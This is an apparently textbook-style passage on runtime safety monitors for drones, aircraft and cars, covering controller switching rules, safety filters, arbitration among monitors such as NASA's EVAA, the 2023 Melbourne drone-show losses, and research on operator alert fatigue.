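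Makers of uncrewed aircraft are testing both systems that alert a pilot to other traffic and systems that avoid it automatically. Reliable Robotics has completed flight tests for the Federal Aviation Administration of a detect-and-avoid system that gives a remote pilot alerts and suggested manoeuvres, AVweb reports. The tests concentrated on the area around airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together than they do en route. A remote pilot there may know that a nearby aircraft is about to turn onto its normal landing path, information that isn't available to a monitor tracking only positions and speeds.

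Vigilant Aerospace's system sends avoidance commands directly to the autopilot while showing the traffic and recommended manoeuvres on a ground display. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes recent flights with a small six-rotor drone. Both companies use versions of the same collision avoidance logic, ACAS X, so the same kind of monitor can either advise a pilot or command an autopilot. The choice depends more on the time available and the radio link. Any delay in the link leaves a remote pilot less time to respond. If the link fails, the pilot receives no alert, but an onboard system can still command the autopilot.

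## Switching automatically and choosing among recoveries

When the taxiing aircraft drifts sideways, an operator has no time to respond, so the switch must be automatic. The designer must decide how early to switch and when to let the primary controller resume control. Aircraft with several monitors also need a rule for choosing between recoveries when one monitor's recovery is a climb and another's is a descent.

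### Placing the switching boundary

The boundary has to leave the recovery controller enough time to act, and some of that time is lost because the monitor checks the machine only at intervals. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots, give a rule that allows for this. If Δ is the time between checks, the rule is:

- While the primary controller has control, switch to the recovery controller if the machine could reach any unsafe state within 2Δ.
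- While the recovery controller has control, switch back only if the machine is inside a stricter safe set, from which no command could make it unsafe within 2Δ.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

"Could reach" covers every command the machine can carry out, however unlikely the primary controller is to give it, so the monitor needs no information about how that controller works.

A small drone illustrates why the rule looks two periods ahead. Suppose it can move towards a wall at up to 1 m/s and reverse instantly. The monitor and the recovery controller each run every half second, but not necessarily at the same moment. If the monitor looked only one period ahead, it would switch when the drone was within 0.5 m of the wall, so a drone at 0.6 m would pass the check. By the next check the drone could be at 0.1 m. The monitor would then switch, but the recovery controller might not run for another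 half second, and the drone could hit the wall before it did. Looking two periods ahead moves the boundary out to 1 m. A drone that just passes the check at 1.1 m is still at least 0.6 m from the wall at the next check, and at least 0.1 m away at the latest moment when the recovery controller could start.

A longer period between checks requires a wider margin between the threshold and the safety limit. If the monitor checked once a second, the taxiing aircraft could drift more than its half-metre margin in two periods.

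The proof that the rule works also requires a strong recovery controller, one that can keep the machine in the safe set indefinitely from any state in that set. For a real drone, the safe set must therefore depend on speed as well as distance, as it did for the car approaching a wall.

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a drone that flew between four points. The trip took an average of 10 seconds with the primary controller alone, but the drone sometimes collided with obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the recovery controller alone and 14 seconds with switching. They then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 km. The recovery controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the primary controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

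The drone still crashed 34 times in those simulations. In every case the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the recovery controller soon enough. If these crashes are in addition to the 109 successful recoveries, about 24% of the dangerous situations ended in a crash. The proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, but the researchers used an ordinary operating system, which doesn't guarantee that. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they did not test one.

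The same rule can handle slower hazards. For the drone's battery, the monitor subtracts the most charge the drone could use in two periods and checks whether the rest is enough to land from its maximum height. To take invented numbers, if landing uses 12% of a full charge and the drone could use 3% in two periods, the drone has to start landing when the charge falls below 15%. The primary controller gets control back only when the charge is above 85%. Because a battery drains slowly, the monitor can check it much less often than it checks the distance to a wall.

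The designer needs a way to determine which states are safe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish explicit methods, which define the set of safe states directly, from implicit methods, which start from a known backup manoeuvre, such as a car braking hard. An implicit monitor can simulate that manoeuvre from the predicted state and check whether it ends safely. The designer then doesn't have to calculate the whole set in advance, but the simulation must finish within the decision period. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a related method, real-time reachability, which analyses the machine's possible future behaviour within the available computing time.

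Runtime checks can replace advance proof of the recovery controller, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. One way is to keep a checked escape plan in reserve and accept a new command only if a new escape plan from the resulting state also passes the check. Their architecture prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands. Designers must then prove that the checker is correct and that its model of the aircraft is accurate.

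Designers can also derive the boundary from a *barrier certificate*, a mathematical function which proves that the system cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones under the recovery controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested this on a model of a microgrid, a small local power network. The primary controller kept control until shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

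### Returning control without rapid switching

A boundary that is safe for switching to the recovery controller can be a poor place to switch back. Suppose the primary controller always flies the drone toward the wall at 1 m/s, and the recovery controller backs it away at the same speed. The table compares a drone that switches to recovery and back to the primary controller at 1 m from the wall with one that switches to recovery at 1 m but switches back at 2.5 m. For simplicity, each change takes effect immediately.

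| Time | Distance, returning at 1 m | Decision | Distance, returning at 2.5 m | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.7 m | Stay with primary | 1.7 m | Stay with primary |
| 0.5 s | 1.2 m | Stay with primary | 1.2 m | Stay with primary |
| 1.0 s | 0.7 m | Switch to recovery | 0.7 m | Switch to recovery |
| 1.5 s | 1.2 m | Return to primary | 1.2 m | Stay with recovery |
| 2.0 s | 0.7 m | Switch to recovery | 1.7 m | Stay with recovery |
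| 2.5 s | 1.2 m | Return to primary | 2.2 m | Stay with recovery |
| 3.0 s | 0.7 m | Switch to recovery | 2.7 m | Return to primary |
| 3.5 s | 1.2 m | Return to primary | 2.2 m | Stay with primary |
| 4.0 s | 0.7 m | Switch to recovery | 1.7 m | Stay with primary |
| 4.5 s | 1.2 m | Return to primary | 1.2 m | Stay with primary |
| 5.0 s | 0.7 m | Switch to recovery | 0.7 m | Switch to recovery |

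The first drone switches controllers nine times in the five seconds, and the second three times. Both stay safe, but rapid switching can make a machine unstable and leaves an operator unable to tell which controller is active.

SOTER's proof would allow either drone. Its conditions guarantee the primary controller only one decision period of control before the next switch. Desai and colleagues used the least strict return set they permit in their drone tests. A designer who wants less switching has to choose a stricter set, which leaves the recovery controller, usually the slower one, in control for longer.

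The recovery controller must also be able to bring the system into the return set. The taxiing aircraft's recovery controller can't, because it only brakes. An aircraft that stops 1.3 m from the centreline is safe but will stay there until the operator steers it back. Returning control automatically would require a recovery controller that can steer.

Waiting for a larger margin does not help if the primary controller will repeat its mistake. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, address this for neural-network primary controllers. They note that in the traditional Simplex architecture the recovery controller kept control permanently after a switch. Their design returns control under one of two conditions. The simpler one is that the machine is far enough from the switching boundary, like the second drone in the table. The other is that the primary controller,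 when simulated for some time ahead, does not trigger another switch. Under the second condition, the drone's recovery controller would stay in charge for as long as the primary controller was still going to fly at the wall.

The network also keeps learning while the recovery controller is in control. At each step the network proposes a command, and the system simulates it without carrying it out. If the command would have put the machine in a state the recovery controller might not be able to get it out of, the network receives a large penalty. Unlike retraining a monitor, this does not weaken the safety case, because the safety case never depended on the primary controller.

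Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training networks to balance an upright pole. In one, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, the system substituted a safe command and trained the network on that. In the other, it trained the network on its own bad command, with a penalty. They tried both methods with two learning algorithms and tested each network from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on substitutes gave an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained with penalties never did, probably because a network trained only on corrected commands gets no evidence that its own were bad. The microgrid researchers combined their barrier certificate with this architecture and found that retraining in service also prevented later violations.

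*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different methods to decide when to leave the primary controller and when to return to it. To decide whether to leave, the system quickly compares the car's expected speed and collision risk under each controller. To decide whether to return, it simulates many possible futures with different weather, traffic and sensor faults. The return decision can take longer because the car is already under the safer controller, and even 100 simulated futures averaged 0.38 seconds. The system applies a penalty for frequent switching only to the return decision, so the penalty never discourages a switch to the safer controller. It also does not return control at intersections, at roundabouts or during lane changes.

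They tested five arrangements in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. The table gives the total number of runs that the car failed to finish.

| Arrangement | Unfinished runs of 120, no camera fault | Unfinished runs of 120, centre camera permanently blocked partway |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller only | 32 | 72 |
| Recovery controller only | 30 | 30 |
| One-way switch to recovery | 31 | 31 |
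| Two-way switch, looking one step ahead | 3 | 33 |
| Dynamic simplex | 1 | 6 |

The recovery controller, which was the simulator's own autopilot, failed every run on one of the tracks, and the one-way design failed there too. Returning control to the primary controller avoided most of these failures, so part of the improvement came from no longer using a bad recovery controller. A designer shouldn't rely on that benefit in a real vehicle.

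When the camera was blocked, looking only one step ahead was no longer enough because the system returned control to a primary controller with an obstructed view. Planning further ahead reduced the unfinished runs from 33 to 6. Without faults, dynamic simplex returned control less often than the simpler two-way switch, averaging 0.7 to 3.0 times per run, depending on the track, compared with 1.5 to 4.7.

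### Correcting, blending or selecting commands

After a hard switch, the primary controller no longer affects the command. An *active set invariance filter*, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, instead keeps the actual command as close as possible to the desired one without violating a safety constraint.

Such filters often use a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At every step, the filter finds the command *u* closest to the desired command for which

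d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The constraint lets the machine approach the edge, but more and more slowly as *h* shrinks. For the drone, *h* is the distance to the wall and *u* is its speed towards it, so d*h*/d*t* is −*u* and the constraint becomes *u* ≤ *αh*. With *α* = 1 per second, a command to fly at 1 m/s passes unchanged at 2 m from the wall. At 0.5 m the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.1 m to 0.1 m/s. The drone slows down smoothly, without the back-and-forth movement of the hard switch.

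The filter depends on an accurate model of how commands move the machine. If wind pushes the drone towards the wall at 0.3 m/s and the model leaves the wind out, the drone hits the wall even though every command satisfies the constraint. The designer can subtract the strongest expected wind speed from the permitted speed, so that within 0.3 m of the wall the filter makes the drone back away. The filter also doesn't give the drone a better plan, so if the primary controller keeps steering towards the wall, the drone may hover beside it until its battery runs down.

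Weighted blending averages the commands of several controllers. This can smooth out small errors, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and another steers right, the blended command drives the car into the tree. Changing the weights gradually during a switch has the same weakness, because the machine briefly follows a command that neither controller gave.

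Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, tested an alternative to blending. Their monitor uses the weather, time of day, road type and distance to other road users to estimate how likely each of 15 neural-network controllers is to break a safety rule. It gives control to the one with the lowest risk, or to a fail-safe controller if that risk is too high. The monitor learns from simulated drives, concentrating on the combinations of controller and conditions for which its estimates are least certain.

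They compared it with a weighted average in two CARLA tasks: staying in lane, and staying in lane while avoiding cars and pedestrians. When the controllers had trained in different conditions from one another, the average broke the safety rule in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the harder ones. Selecting one controller improved the results by around 30%, even without the fail-safe. With the fail-safe available and a false-switch rate of 30% allowed, up to 80% of the lane-keeping runs and 70% of the harder ones were safe.

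Blending did better when all the controllers had trained on the full range of conditions. On the lane-keeping task, averaging their outputs then slightly outperformed selection without a fail-safe, probably because choosing among controllers with similar strengths gains little and averaging can cancel their random errors.

Even in the best results, 20% to 30% of runs were unsafe, so this monitor could not replace a switching boundary like SOTER's. Its mathematical guarantee is only that, with enough training, its choices approach those of the best monitor of the same mathematical form, which may still be wrong. In one test it could not reliably distinguish heavy rain at noon from heavy rain at sunset. It would be sensible to let it pick the primary controller for current conditions while a separate monitor enforces the safety limit.

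### When monitors demand different manoeuvres

SOTER lets a designer build a large system from separate modules, each with its own monitor, primary controller and recovery controller. The drone has one module for planning its path, one for following it and one for the battery. The safety guarantees still hold when the modules are combined, provided that no two modules control the same output. Desai and colleagues left open what to do when a switch in one module requires another module to switch too.

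Terrain and traffic monitors can't meet that condition because both need to steer the same aircraft. Voting can't choose between them either, since they watch for different hazards. ASTM's F3269-21 therefore requires an arbitrator that selects exactly one source of commands. The arbitrator's rule has to give one answer for every combination of reports, including ties, and the answer should not depend on which report arrives first. Five monitors that each either report or stay silent have 32 combinations, few enough for engineers to check every one.

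NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), the design with separate monitors that Hook and Skoog describe, ranks hazards by how much harm they could do. When a monitor detects a violation, it sends a request for a manoeuvre, along with the consequence of not making it. The Moral Compass component selects the request with the most severe consequence, and another component translates it into commands for the autopilot.

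The ranking reflects what each collision would destroy. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classes an uncrewed aircraft's collision with another aircraft as loss of life and its collision with the ground as loss of property. Flying too close to other traffic without a risk of collision counts only as bad behaviour. On a crewed aircraft, hitting the ground would also kill people, so the two collisions would rank equally and the designer would need another rule, such as dealing with the more imminent one first.

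Responding to the most important monitor does not always produce the best manoeuvre. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has another aircraft above it, rising ground below and an airspace boundary to the left.

| Manoeuvre | Other aircraft | Ground | Airspace boundary | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Collision | Clear | Stays inside | Loss of life |
| Descend | Clear | Collision | Stays inside | Loss of property |
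| Turn left | Clear | Clear | Crosses it | Broken rule |

If the traffic monitor requests a descent, choosing the request with the highest consequence saves the other aircraft but destroys the drone. A system that compared the worst outcome of each manoeuvre would choose the left turn instead. Skoog's diagram for EVAA's second phase lists "non-viable" manoeuvres graded by consequence, which suggests the designers intended to rule out manoeuvres that solve one problem by causing a worse one.

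Probability also matters. If the Moral Compass used only consequences, a traffic monitor reporting a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision would override a terrain monitor reporting near-certain loss of the drone. The traffic monitor's trigger threshold would then set the smallest risk to life that outweighs losing the drone. NASA writes that the Moral Compass also weighs "the odds of safety", but gives no formula.

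EVAA has a second switch that handles degraded conditions, such as failing sensors. An integrity manager checks the system's health and whether its data are consistent. Hook and Skoog explain that the second switch still allows the safety monitors to work in an emergency. For example, an aircraft making a forced landing still needs to avoid hills. Hook and Skoog also note that emergency systems may differ in how certain their results are, which is another reason to separate them from the normal recoveries.

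An early version of EVAA began flight tests in May 2017. Skoog shows control passing between waypoint following, an airspace boundary monitor and ground collision avoidance as a small drone flew near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. Norris and Warwick report in *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* that the team planned to test the fuller version on two larger drones. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) explains that the pandemic prevented the team from completing those flights and that the team moved to simulators in different locations.

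NASA reports that in simulation EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small uncrewed aircraft. Its forced-landing system was at least as safe as human pilots flying within line of sight in rural and wilderness areas. NASA does not give the underlying rates, so it is hard to judge how often the monitors conflicted or how often the Moral Compass chose badly.

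The defence company Shield AI has since flown a related design with a partner led by Skoog, so the flights continue the EVAA work rather than test it independently. The results come from the company's own account in *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025). In June 2025 a ground collision monitor on a Cessna 170 gave "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August the monitor took control of a small remote-controlled aircraft after Shield AI's autonomy software planned a route into simulated terrain.

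In November the team combined ground collision avoidance with a function that keeps the aircraft well clear of traffic, on a third aircraft, a Bearhawk 5. In one scenario the aircraft was caught between traffic on its right and terrain, and it avoided both by turning left and climbing. Multi-monitor designs are meant to resolve such conflicts. But Logan does not report how many times the team flew the scenario, how often the system failed or how many false switches occurred. The aircraft detected traffic only from positions that other aircraft broadcast by radio, so the tests did not cover aircraft that broadcast nothing. Logan lists those as part of the next phase.

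### Recoveries that are hazardous themselves

Some recoveries cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. A *geofence* is a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross, and a drone may enforce it by flight termination (cutting its motors or opening a parachute). This stops the drone from flying away, but it can still cause harm where it lands. Skoog's plans for EVAA pair airspace boundaries with "safe-ditch" management, so the system has to account for where the aircraft will land.

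Where a drone lands after its motors are cut affects where the termination boundary should be. A drone flying at 15 m/s and 100 m above the ground falls for about 4.5 seconds after its motors stop and, ignoring air resistance, travels another 68 m horizontally. If it cuts its motors at the geofence, it lands well outside. A parachute can increase this distance. At a descent rate of 5 m/s, the drone spends 20 seconds in the air, and a wind of 8 m/s carries it 160 m.

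The designer would normally want the drone to try a milder recovery first, such as braking to a hover. If it slows at 5 m/s², braking from 15 m/s takes 22.5 m. It has to start braking a little over 90 m from the geofence so that it can still cut its motors 68 m away if braking fails. The extra recovery reduces the area in which the drone can fly normally, but it makes the dangerous motor cutoff much rarer.

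The loss of a drone swarm in Melbourne on 14 July 2023 shows how a recovery can become less useful during a flight. An operator launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2025) found that soon after launch the pilot saw, both by eye and from errors on the ground control computer, that several drones were out of position. The swarm still began moving automatically towards the show area, and the errors became more serious. Nobody was hurt, but an early ATSB notice lists activated failsafe modes, collisions with the water and between drones, and several drones that escaped the geofence.

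Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River* says that 191 drones remained at the bottom of the river. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, describes the losses as attempted emergency landings in the river, but its counts predate the official report. The official notice also mentions collisions, so emergency landings probably do not explain every loss.

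Landing immediately is a reasonable default over an empty field, but over a harbour it destroys the drone. It may still be the right choice if the drone would otherwise fly out of control towards spectators, because a ranking by consequence would place people's safety above the loss of the drone. The operator had a better option earlier, when drones still above the launch site could presumably have landed on solid ground. A monitor that blocked the move towards the harbour while any drone was out of position would have preserved that option.

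Wind can also cause the primary controller and the recovery to fail together. A gust that pushes a drone out of formation also makes it harder for the drone to fly back to its launch site, and hundreds of drones returning at once may collide. The ATSB describes a test the night before the show that used only ten drones, so it could not have revealed problems that arise only when many drones fly together. According to DroneXL (2025), nobody had checked the wind speed at altitude before the show. The flight team has since added wind tests with single drones before launch. The pilot had not known that the control software could display the wind speed, and the ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add visual and audio alerts for abnormal conditions.

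## Alerting an operator without causing alert fatigue

Extra alerts, like those the ATSB recommended after the Melbourne drone show, help only if the pilot still responds to them after months of use. After many false or needless alerts, a pilot may respond more slowly or not at all, which is called *alert fatigue*. A designer can use arithmetic to predict some of this problem before anyone uses the system.

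### Why good monitors can give mostly false alerts

Suppose that the three monitors from the taxiing example alert an operator instead of applying the brakes, on vehicles slow enough for a person to respond. A real drift occurs once per 1,000 hours. With 10% of the monitors' errors shared, as in the voting example, the "any" rule catches 99.5% of drifts and gives 28 false alarms per 1,000 hours. The share of its alerts that are true, known as the *positive predictive value*, is therefore

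0.995 / (0.995 + 28) = 3.4%.

The rule misses only one drift in 200, yet 28 of every 29 alerts are false because drifts are rare. Even if the rule caught every drift, about 3.4% of alerts would be true. If a drift occurred every 10 hours, 78% of the same monitors' alerts would be true.

| Rule | Drifts missed | Alerts that are true | Time between alerts, one operator with 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
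| Any | 0.5% | 3% | 1.7 hours |
| Two of three | 1.1% | 50% | 25 hours |
| All | 13% | 46% | 27 hours |

The "two of three" rule misses about 6 more drifts in every 1,000 than the "any" rule, but it avoids about 27,000 false alarms over the same million hours, or 4,500 for each extra miss. If the alerts switched control automatically, the designer would only have to weigh the misses against the false switches. An operator may also respond differently to true alerts because of the false ones. If the operator fails to act on 0.6% more of the true alerts under "any" than under "two of three", the "any" rule loses its advantage in detection.

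### Experiments on false alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses on people doing two tasks at once. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long, the gauge left its permitted range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm. The other three groups had different ones:

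- A perfect alarm sounded for all 40 failures and at no other time.
- A false-alarm-prone alarm sounded for all 40 failures, but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials.
- A miss-prone alarm never sounded falsely, but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The two imperfect alarms were each right in 60% of trials. The table gives average response times and *d′*, a measure of how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings.

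| Alarm | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alarm | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | No alarms | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| False-alarm-prone | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Miss-prone | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm often gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm often missed events did not differ significantly from those with no alarm.

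Researchers separate *compliance*, which is how a person responds when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is how far the person trusts the alarm when it is silent. In this experiment, misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both, though one might expect them to reduce only compliance. When the false-alarm-prone alarm was silent, the gauge was always normal, so the students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. They kept checking it anyway, and followed the target less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier drone simulation study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues that also tracked eye movements, likewise found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the underlying gauges.

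The students agreed with 93% of true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge, which would explain the extra 1.3 seconds. In the earlier time-budget example with 8 seconds of warning, adding 1.3 seconds to the median response would raise the share of late responses from 21% to about 46%.

Half of the experiment's trials contained a failure, whereas a vehicle operator might wait weeks for a real hazard. Each group had only eight students, who knew in advance which kind of error to expect and had practised for minutes instead of years.

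Results differ across studies on which error is worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a tracking task and a traffic display with an imperfect alert. They report that performance improved when the alert was set to give four false alarms for every miss. The results may differ because Dixon and colleagues' alarm was more skewed toward false alarms, with 32 false alarms and no misses. The effect may also depend on how hard the raw information is to check.

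*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports driving experiments in which participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. This conflicts with earlier findings that people use a warning more when it is more reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate, and one in which false alarms helped because drivers who ignored the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. A designer therefore can't predict operators' responses from the false-alarm rate alone and has to measure them on the actual task.

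### The 70% rule of thumb

Designers sometimes quote 70% as the reliability below which an aid is worse than none, a figure from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies that compared people with an imperfect aid to people without one. They estimated the break-even point at 65%, but with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

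This reliability is the percentage of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including correct decisions not to alert. It can be much higher than the share of alerts that are true. If the taxiing monitors make one judgement a minute, they make 60,000 in 1,000 hours. Under the "any" rule, about 28 of those are wrong, so the system is more than 99.9% reliable by this measure even though 97% of its alerts are false.

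Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty evaluating a system that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The system passed the 65% mark when they counted all its correct silences and failed when they counted none. They also looked for a break-even point in the share of alerts that were true, but the studies showed no statistically reliable relationship. A designer therefore cannot use the 70% rule to decide whether it is acceptable for 3% or 50% of alerts to be true.

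### Fatigue, distrust and sensible neglect

A late response to an alert can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts | Responses slow down as alerts per hour rise, even if the share of true ones stays the same | Fewer alerts or more operators |
| Distrust after false alarms | Responses slow down as the share of true alerts falls, even if the number stays the same | More accurate alerts, or an easy way to check them |
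| Sensible neglect | The operator skips particular kinds of alert but responds promptly to others | Remove those alerts or move them to a log |

Responding to an alert is worthwhile only if *pH* > *c*, where *p* is the share of alerts that are true, *H* is the loss from ignoring a real hazard, and *c* is the loss from responding. Otherwise, ignoring the alert is sensible. The loss from ignoring a drift has to be at least twice the loss from responding under "two of three", and 29 times under "any". A collision easily meets both thresholds, but a slight drift that the automatic brakes will catch anyway may not.

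People do not necessarily do this calculation. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true. An operator who did this under the "any" rule would ignore about 97% of real drifts, however serious they were.

Hospitals have the most experience with alarm fatigue. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms were false or clinically insignificant. These two kinds of alarm need different remedies, but the range combines them. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) reports 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, in an American hospital accreditor's records from January 2009 to June 2012. Those totals don't separate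 harm caused by alarm fatigue from harm caused by alarms that were off or out of earshot.

In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments and measured how the number of alarms affected the time staff took to confirm them. At the two busier hospitals, an alarm sounded 120 times an hour on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The median rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour for low-severity ones.

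On these figures, doubling the alarm rate at a busy department would delay confirmation of high-severity alarms by about a second and low-severity ones by about 25 seconds. This looks more like staff sensibly prioritizing under pressure than general exhaustion. However, confirming an alarm on a monitor is not the same as treating the patient, and the study observed existing variation in the number of alarms rather than changing it.

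Results from a children's hospital are less reassuring. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work and found that nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The two studies measured different actions in different wards, so both may be right.

Surveys suggest that alarm fatigue has causes besides false alarms. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira, 2026), about 60% of the nurses said that alarms competed with noise from other equipment, and 21% considered nurse staffing inadequate. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in reported fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue simply built up with exposure, one would expect the nurses who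 worked more days to report more of it. But only 70 nurses took part, and the most fatigued may already have cut their hours.

### When alerts disagree

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) notes that nurses often have to choose between simultaneous alarms from different patients. An operator with several monitors on one machine may also receive alerts that contradict each other about the same situation.

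In *Dissonance Between Multiple Alerting Systems*, Song and Kuchar (2003) define two alerting systems as being in *dissonance* when their outputs conflict about whether a threat exists, how serious it is or what to do about it. Dissonance can result from sensor errors or from differences between the systems' rules, even when both sets of rules work as intended. Song and Kuchar also distinguish a conflict in what the systems indicate from a conflict that the operator perceives. An operator who knows why two systems differ may see no contradiction.

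One method describes each system's alerting rule in terms of the state of the machine, then finds the states in which the outputs conflict. In an invented example, two monitors watch the gap between a vehicle and the one ahead of it. The distance monitor alerts when the gap is less than 20 m, and the time monitor alerts when the vehicle would close the gap in less than 4 seconds at its current closing speed.

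| Gap | Closing speed | Time to contact | Distance monitor | Time monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2 m/s | 15 s | Silent | Silent |
| 15 m | 1 m/s | 15 s | Alert | Silent |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 3 s | Silent | Alert |
| 15 m | 5 m/s | 3 s | Alert | Alert |

The monitors disagree in the middle two rows even with perfect sensors, and the designer can calculate for how long. At a steady closing speed of *c* m/s, the distance monitor alerts at 20 m and the time monitor at 4*c* metres, so the alerts start |20 − 4*c*|/*c* seconds apart. At 5 m/s they start together. At 10 m/s the time monitor alerts 2 seconds before the distance monitor, which the operator may hardly notice. At 1 m/s the operator hears the distance alert for 16 seconds before the time monitor alerts.

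The long disagreement is the less dangerous of the two, but it may lead the operator to believe that the distance monitor alerts too readily. A designer could remove the disagreement by making the distance monitor ignore slow approaches, or explain it by displaying "close, closing slowly". Making both monitors use the same rule would also remove it, but would lose the diversity that led the designer to install two.

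Conflicting instructions are worse than conflicting warnings because the operator can't follow both. Airliners avoid one such conflict by giving the ground proximity system priority over the collision avoidance system (TCAS). TCAS does not tell the crew to climb or descend while the ground proximity system is giving a warning.

### Remedies and what they can hide

Ranking gives the operator a single recommendation, but it hides the lower-ranked hazard. A crew that pulls up from terrain receives no climb or descend instruction for the aircraft above. Ranking can also hide disagreement between monitors. If monitor A places the taxiing aircraft a metre left of the line and monitor B places it a metre right, the display might show only "steer right". An operator who could see the disagreement would have reason to stop and look outside.

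*Likelihood alerts* keep some of that information by indicating how probable the hazard is. In the taxiing example, a report from one monitor could produce a quiet message, and a report from a second could produce a loud alert. When any one monitor can trigger an alert, about 27 of the 29 alerts per 1,000 hours never get a second report, and only about 1 in 4,500 of those is real. Making them quiet seems to lose almost nothing, unless the same conditions make drifts hard for every monitor to detect. Heavy rain did this in the earlier example, where 3% of all drifts produced only one report, so the quiet messages would matter most in the rain.

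The experimental support for likelihood alerts is mixed. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) compared a four-level alert with an on-off one. Six students completed about 8,000 trials, and the four-level alert helped only when their other task was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two. Adding levels did little harm in these studies, but a designer shouldn't count on it to compensate for a poor monitor.

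Letting the operator check an alert has better support. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated chemical plant in which the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When few alarms were true, participants who could not check them ignored many, while those who could look at the underlying data ignored far fewer, even when looking took more effort. Under heavier workload, participants who could check again ignored more alarms. Checking takes time, so it suits a slow change such as fading daylight better than a fast one such as a sideways drift.

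Grouping alerts by cause keeps a single fault from flooding the operator with messages. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists closely linked equipment as a common cause of nuisance alarms, along with small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety. For example, if the satellite receiver fails, monitor A reports a lost signal, monitor C reports growing uncertainty, and the map display reports an unknown position. A single "satellite position lost" message can show the operator the cause and all three consequences together. However, grouping can hide a second fault that happens at the same time. If the wheel sensor behind monitor C also fails, the software may group C's report under the satellite fault, even though C should have taken over. A safer rule is to group only the consequences that the first fault can explain and raise a new alert for anything else.

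To keep small fluctuations from repeatedly triggering an alert, a monitor needs a delay or separate thresholds for starting and clearing the alert. But a delay hides any hazard that develops before it ends, as a sideways drift would.

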